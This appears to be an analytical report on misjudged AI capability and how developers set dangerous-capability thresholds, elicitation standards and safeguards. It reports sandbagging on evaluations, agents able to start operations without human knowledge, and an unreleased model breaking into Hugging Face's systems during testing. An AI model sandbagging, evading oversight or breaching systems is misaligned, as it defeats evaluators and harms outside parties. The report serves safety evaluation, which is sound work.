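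There is little sign that the October mistake delayed belief in the May result. Mathematicians could check the proof without trusting OpenAI, so the company's record hardly mattered once they had checked it. The December 2024 survey shows that expectations of AI in mathematics were already low before the mistake. Around August 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote about language models' weakness at forecasting. He had also doubted that they could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but he gave up that doubt in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) because models were solving important open problems.

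The October episode may still have made people more suspicious of unchecked announcements. That suspicion would be justified, and it would cause longer delays in subjects where checking takes years.

The mockery also drew attention away from GPT-5's success in finding old solutions that Bloom, who knew the problems well, had not found. Such solutions can be hard to find when their authors used different terms or did not mention Erdős. Weil was wrong to credit the model with solving problems when it had only searched the literature, but anyone who concluded from the episode that it was useless to mathematicians would also have been wrong.

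### When is a piece of code good enough?

Evidence about present ability is more divided. In March 2026, METR published a study of how reliably passing the tests in SWE-bench Verified indicates that a model's code is good enough to use. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI.

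The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although every one had been good enough in the past. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by this figure:

adjusted rate = maintainers' acceptance rate / 0.68.

A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 points below their benchmark scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

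Some of the rejected changes had passed the tests even though they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, because better instructions might have fixed many of these faults. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can revise their work after a reviewer's comments.

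The study found much less error in the other direction. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The models had failed fewer than half of the problems, so correcting for wrongly rejected solutions at that rate would add less than 2 points to their scores. But the sample was small, and the result is compatible with a rate as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which focused on problems that a model often failed, found many more tests that could reject valid solutions.

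METR and OpenAI reached different conclusions partly because they used different standards. OpenAI asked whether the tests fairly judged a solution to the problem as written, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the code. Underestimation is a serious risk when evaluators want to know whether a model can solve a problem at all, especially among the few problems a strong model still fails. But if they want work that a professional would accept without changes, evaluators who rely on automatic tests often give the model too much credit.

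METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Acceptance rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

### The developers who felt faster

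A model's ability to write code does not show how much time it will save a programmer. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial involved 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

METR (2025) considered the developers' poor judgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more generally. A second trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, supported this caution (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part again and needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, while the new participants needed an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

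Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the result as an 18% rise in productivity, because METR itself considered the data too unreliable to support this. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

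For example, a developer might have ten tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would reduce the total from 40 hours to 22. But if the developer left out the longest task, both totals would be 20 hours and the trial would find no benefit. METR thinks omissions like this probably make its estimates too low. The first trial showed that developers were overestimating AI, but about a year later the same method probably underestimated it.

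### Why usefulness lags behind ability

Some of the most famous failed predictions about AI concern whole jobs or industries. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read images better than they did. Hospitals still employ radiologists, who also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing. Even if AI had improved as quickly as he predicted, hospitals would still have needed people for the rest of the job.

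In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived much later and in far smaller numbers. Besides driving well on most roads, a robotaxi has to handle rare dangers safely and satisfy regulators.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for such delays in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish three kinds of progress. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each happens at its own pace, and that large economic effects will take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

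Safety slows product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but this has taken more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is available in old records but comes too late for an early warning.

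Adoption can be slower still. Electric motors brought few gains in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings and work around the motors. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks favour the parts of a job that are easy to mark. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam gives little weight to practical work such as planning a case, where competent lawyers may disagree. They conclude that the AI community consistently overestimates the technology's effects on the world. People can overestimate these effects while underestimating future test scores, and the forecasting records suggest that they have often done both.

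Recent internal figures from OpenAI support part of their argument. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, without human help, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

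METR's formula converts the agents' success rates at the two task lengths into rough time horizons of a little over two hours for a 50% chance of finishing and about 15 minutes for an 80% chance. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes, compared with 27 hours extrapolated from benchmarks for September's best models. Much of that 133-fold difference disappears when Naam compares the same models.

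The same figures also show rapid improvement, however. In March, the agents had finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that professionals usually gained only modestly from AI, which is probably less true of programming now. But faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall research progress will probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) mentions a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it.

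Revenue depends on the benefits customers expect from AI, so it is an imperfect measure of how useful AI is. Even the optimists in Epoch AI's survey expected only about half of what the companies earned, which seems to be evidence that people underestimate AI's usefulness. But the developers in METR's first trial might happily have paid for tools that were slowing them down. Todd, who argues that most people underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment.

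On the evidence so far, people have more often expected AI to transform work too soon than too late. Narayanan and Kapoor's longer forecast can't be judged yet, because they predict change over decades. The history of electricity also suggests that early disappointment is a poor guide to a technology's final effect, since factories did eventually become much more productive.

### How people choose which forecasts to score

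Two recent scorecards seem to contradict each other. Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

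Both results can be right, because the scorecards cover different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger records "the loudest public predictions", and all five of its settled ones said AI would achieve something by a certain date. A sample like this can reveal overestimates but is unlikely to reveal underestimates. Someone who said in 2022 that AI would not win an Olympiad gold medal for 20 years probably attracted much less attention.

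Todd's scoring has a different problem with timing. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October. By then, a forecast could be proved too low if the actual result had already passed it, but it could not be proved too high until the end of December. Todd does acknowledge that one prediction, for revenue, may turn out too optimistic.

Forecasting questions are also easier to write about benchmarks than about usefulness, because a benchmark gives a definite number on a definite date. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a Metaculus question that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040, but they could be right about the exams without having predicted much about work. If most questions are about exams and similar tests, the record will contain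 many underestimates of fast-rising scores and few overestimates of slower changes in workplaces.

The Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament and Epoch AI's survey avoid some of these problems because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Forecasters in all three tended to underestimate benchmark scores, though only slightly on some tests in Epoch AI's survey. Two of the three also asked about wider effects or activity, and forecasters erred in both directions on those questions.

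No comparable record exists for present ability. To create one, researchers would need to take a random sample of tasks that models attempted in ordinary work and re-examine the apparent successes and failures with equal care. METR's maintainer study came close for one kind of work, but its reviewers examined more than eight times as many passes as failures.

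## What does this mean for dangerous-capability thresholds?

A developer has to decide which safeguards a new model needs before anyone has a complete record of what it can do. Leading companies have therefore set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards must apply. The company may restrict a model unnecessarily if evaluators overestimate its abilities, or release one that can help someone carry out a serious attack if they underestimate them.

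### Thresholds in the current frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Staff run early-warning tests and compare the results with an alert threshold, which is set low enough that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a critical level, even if some time passes between tests. A model that triggers an alert gets a closer assessment. If the model has reached a critical level, the company must judge the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable before releasing it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, objects that these decisions depend on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

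OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

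Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Two other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

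Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of these recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

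Some thresholds are also hard to test before release. Anthropic would consider its research threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the speed of AI progress if automation was a plausible cause. Evaluators can estimate whether either is likely, but no set of tasks can measure them directly.

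### Why failed tests are not enough

A successful test puts a lower limit on a model's ability, because the model can do at least what it did in the test. But to decide that safeguards are unnecessary, a developer needs an upper limit. The developer has to know that nobody will get the model to do something dangerous, even people who try harder than the evaluators did.

Google DeepMind's framework says that a model below all the framework's capability levels poses an acceptable risk, because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed for serious harm. That conclusion is reasonable only if the tests would have revealed those capabilities.

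Developers can try to justify such a conclusion with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument a developer can use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it or its users tried. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks.

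To make the argument, a developer lists the ways a model could contribute to an attack and works out which abilities each would require. It then designs proxy tasks that resemble parts of the attack or are easier than the attack itself. If the model fails these tasks after a serious effort to elicit its abilities, the developer concludes that it would also fail at the attack.

The conclusion can be wrong if the developer has overlooked a way to do harm, or if an attacker can avoid the step that the model failed. It can also be wrong if the proxy task is easier for people but not for the model. GPT-6 Astra solved few KenKen puzzles when it didn't write out its reasoning, but this doesn't show that it would fail at everything people find harder.

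The argument also assumes that evaluators are at least as good at elicitation as anyone who might misuse the model. This is a strong assumption, given that AISI measured much longer time horizons just by raising the token budget.

### When elicitation can set an upper limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that sets an upper limit on how dangerous a model will be in a particular setting. An ordinary benchmark score therefore doesn't qualify. To set this limit, evaluators replace each person or model they are worried about with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary.

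When the worry is malicious users, a red team stands in for them by trying to make the model do harm. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber those terrorists and have better skills, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists will probably fail too. The same team could not adequately stand in for a government with thousands of specialists.

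This reasoning applies only to current methods. If someone invents a better scaffold next year, the red team's failure will be out of date. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve. If the results become more worrying, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards, unless it has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them.

Evaluators also have to consider whether the model did worse in the test than it might later. They often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Redwood Research argues that this training probably removes habits that also show up in ordinary tasks, such as a general reluctance to give dangerous answers. It may not remove sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on one particular test.

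A stronger method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, but this works only if the training tasks bring out the same problem as the test tasks. Suppose evaluators randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test set, in which case the training will not have corrected the problem directly.

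The training also has to reward the model's best work, which is difficult if people can't recognise or demonstrate it. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that learned to imitate the experts might give up a strategy that suited it better. Evaluators can practise elicitation on models with deliberately hidden abilities, but only up to a level of performance they already know how to produce. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, so any upper limit it provides on a model's abilities depends on assumptions that evaluators can support but not prove.

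### How sure does a developer need to be?

A developer that isn't certain whether a model has the dangerous ability has to weigh two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability. Let M be the harm from a missed danger that the omitted safeguards would have prevented, and let F be the burden of a false alarm, when the developer applies safeguards that the model doesn't need.

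If the developer treats the threshold as crossed, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, its expected loss is p × M. It should therefore treat the threshold as crossed when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should apply the safeguards when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer should then apply the safeguards even if it is 95% sure that they are unnecessary.

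A long series of failed tests may not bring the probability that a model has the capability below this cutoff, because the tests might share a fault. If the chance of such a fault is 10%, as in the calculation at the start of this report, the failures are at most ten times as likely from a model that lacks the capability as from one that has it. Evaluators who start with a probability of 50% can then never get below 1/11, or about 9%.

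More generally, let O be the initial odds that the model has the ability, and let q be the chance of a shared fault. Failures alone can justify leaving out the safeguards only if

O × q < F / M.

q has to be below 5% if the odds are even and a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A second set of tests can help if a different team runs it with different tools. If each set has a 10% chance of a fault and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both are faulty is 1%. But if both teams use the same inadequate token budget, the second set helps much less.

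The initial probability matters just as much. If a small model is much weaker than models that already seem safe, evaluators might start with a probability of 1%. This is below the 4.8% cutoff, so the developer could reasonably skip an expensive investigation.

The formula requires an estimate of how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, and people disagree enormously about that. If a missed danger is 200 times as bad instead of 20 times, the cutoff falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. But anyone who thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm should reject "more likely than not" as the standard for applying safeguards.

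### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the company to keep the weaker standard only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In one trial, people with help from Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. This made it hard to argue that the model was far from the threshold, though it did not show that the participants could have made a weapon.

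Anthropic published no probability, but its decision follows the same logic as the formula. The safeguards included filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests, so most users would rarely notice them. A false alarm would therefore do relatively little harm, so even a modest chance that the model was dangerous could justify the safeguards.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the weaker standard. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected that Anthropic repeatedly called Sonnet 4 less capable than Opus 4 without explaining how it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. If Opus 4 might have been well above the threshold, a somewhat weaker model might have been above it too.

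The same difficulty soon arose with the next thresholds. In November 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out for models that scored below certain levels on benchmarks, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those levels. The judgment relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the job. These employees knew the model's weaknesses well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

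In biology, experts who used Opus 4.5 did much better than those who used earlier models, but their plans still contained mistakes that would have made them fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the next threshold, though less clearly than the company would have liked. For AI research, it decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future leading model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That way, it would meet the policy's requirement without having to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

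### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra in August 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

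OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

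On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

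GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate under these conditions is above about 78%. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Both could make the model look better at attacking a real company than it is. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so an attacker who faced more resistance could still afford many attempts.

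Testing the models without their safeguards was an appropriate way to measure ability, since an attacker might get around the safeguards or steal a model. But the results do not show what someone could do with the public versions.

AISI considers its findings consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The findings mainly support the part of the Critical definition about new attacks on well-protected targets, because the models had to find their own way into a network with no planted route. OpenAI's own tests are better evidence of whether the models can find flaws in many real-world systems.

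Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes further tests on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. This doesn't contradict the Critical rating, which does not require success against the hardest targets, and it doesn't put an upper limit on what GPT-6 Astra could do with more effort.

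OpenAI strengthened its safeguards almost four months before AISI published these results. If it had waited for outside proof, it would have developed and released GPT-6 Astra without the stronger safeguards.

### Do company reports support their claims?

Outsiders can assess such decisions only if companies explain how they get from test scores to conclusions about danger. Stein-Perlman found that in 2025 they usually didn't. OpenAI's o3 did well on all four biology tests in its report and matched or beat experts on three, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results with human scores.

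The elicitation also looked poor in some cases. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored one version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 and the next at 0.24, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even so, the gap between the two evaluators' scores for the older version was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two versions.

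Google DeepMind once raised a score from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta was right to call its model safe, but its tests did not show this.

Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing striking examples, so readers cannot infer from them how large the typical error was. One reader replied that high thresholds might be reasonable because tests leave out much of the long, messy work of a real attack. A company could defend a high threshold this way, but it would have to say so and identify the missing work it expects the model to fail at.

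*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comment on the 2025 version, similarly criticized OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability as vague and said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than a year and a half after publishing that version, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets specific duties on elicitation. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

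The code's signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art when they evaluate the most serious risks. These methods must minimise the chance that evaluators underestimate the model or that the model deceives them. The code mentions techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds, and more computing power during the test. Evaluators must match both the elicitation that malicious users could realistically carry out and the tools and scaffolds that the developer expects people to use with the model.

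The duty to match malicious users resembles Redwood Research's idea of a bounding adversary. Under this duty, a company would find it hard to defend a test with a tiny token budget if an attacker could cheaply use a larger one. But what counts as "state of the art" changes as methods improve, and the company is the first to judge whether its own methods qualify.

The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for possible under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Signatories must generally bring in independent evaluators too, unless, for example, a model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe.

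California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their elicitation methods. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European code.

A company can comply with such rules and still run unacceptable risks. METR (2025) wrote a template framework, based mainly on the European code, for any developer to copy, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

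### Comparing the remedies

A safety margin lets a developer act before a test shows that a model is dangerous. The margin has to cover ability that the test misses as well as progress before the next test. Suppose that ability doubles every D months, that the next test is T months away, and that better elicitation would multiply the measured ability by g. If L is the dangerous level, the developer should set the alert at

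L / (g × 2^(T/D)).

Suppose that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. In February 2026, AISI estimated D for cyberattacks at 4.7 months, and its larger token budget raised the measured horizon about sevenfold. An evaluator using the smaller budget and testing every six months would have to set the alert at about 2.4 hours. Testing every three months would raise the alert to about 3.7 hours. Using the larger budget every six months would raise it to about 16.5 hours, so better elicitation would help much more than testing twice as often.

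Margins are harder to set in practice, because danger rarely depends on a single number and progress isn't steady. When scores are close to a test's maximum, the test may also not show how much margin remains.

Regular tests after a model's release can catch improvements in scaffolds and other methods. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version shows a substantial gain in ability that could undermine the earlier judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk assessment of its models every three to six months, and extra ones for significantly more capable models.

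Tests before release may come too late if a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a leading model. It treated complete safety cases as a long-term aim, because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

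Testing a model fine-tuned for the worst case gives more direct and much more convincing evidence of what an attacker could achieve than testing the ordinary model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these versions were below its threshold for High capability. However, a developer would have to repeat this work for each kind of danger, and someone else might later find a better training method.

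For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a precaution that took less work. It tested several versions from different stages of training, including some without safeguards, and counted the best score any of them achieved. This guards against judging a model by a version that happens to be weak in one subject, but it cannot reveal an ability that the tests fail to bring out of any version.

Outside testers may notice faults in a model that the company's own staff share, but they depend on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard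 to stop.

The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR let them remove non-public information and disclosed omissions only if it considered them highly relevant. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to its conclusions, partly to preserve its working relationships. An outside tester under these conditions is less independent than an inspector with a legal right of access.

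These remedies work best together because each deals with a different source of error. A margin allows for progress that a worst-case model cannot capture, and the model can show whether the margin for elicitation was too small. Outside testers can check both if they have enough access.

### Is precaution too costly?

One objection is that precaution makes thresholds meaningless. If a developer must apply safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger, and no test can completely rule it out, every model will count as dangerous. In a post on cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

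The decision rule still allows a developer to treat a model as safe without being certain, provided the remaining probability is below the cutoff, as it will be for many small or specialised models. If almost every leading model exceeds the cutoff, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, so the developer can make the safeguards standard for all of them and concentrate on the next threshold.

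A stronger objection is that false alarms do harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. If those people can't use the model to find a flaw, an attacker may find it first.

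The loss from a false alarm, F, should therefore include harm to defenders and other users as well as the company's expenses. A higher F raises the cutoff, so precaution isn't automatically the right choice. But developers can lower F by designing narrower safeguards. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and then expand access for defensive work. Developers also pay some of the cost of building safeguards only once, because they can reuse them for later models.

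Developers can also respond in stages. Google DeepMind's alert threshold triggers a closer assessment, and OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. An early warning that leads to a few weeks of extra testing has a much lower F than one that stops a release, so it can reasonably have a much lower cutoff.

One developer's precautions will prevent less harm if another company already offers an equally capable model without safeguards. This reduces M and raises the developer's cutoff. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models are available when deciding if a risk is acceptable. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy and suggests that the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers,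 possibly through national regulation.
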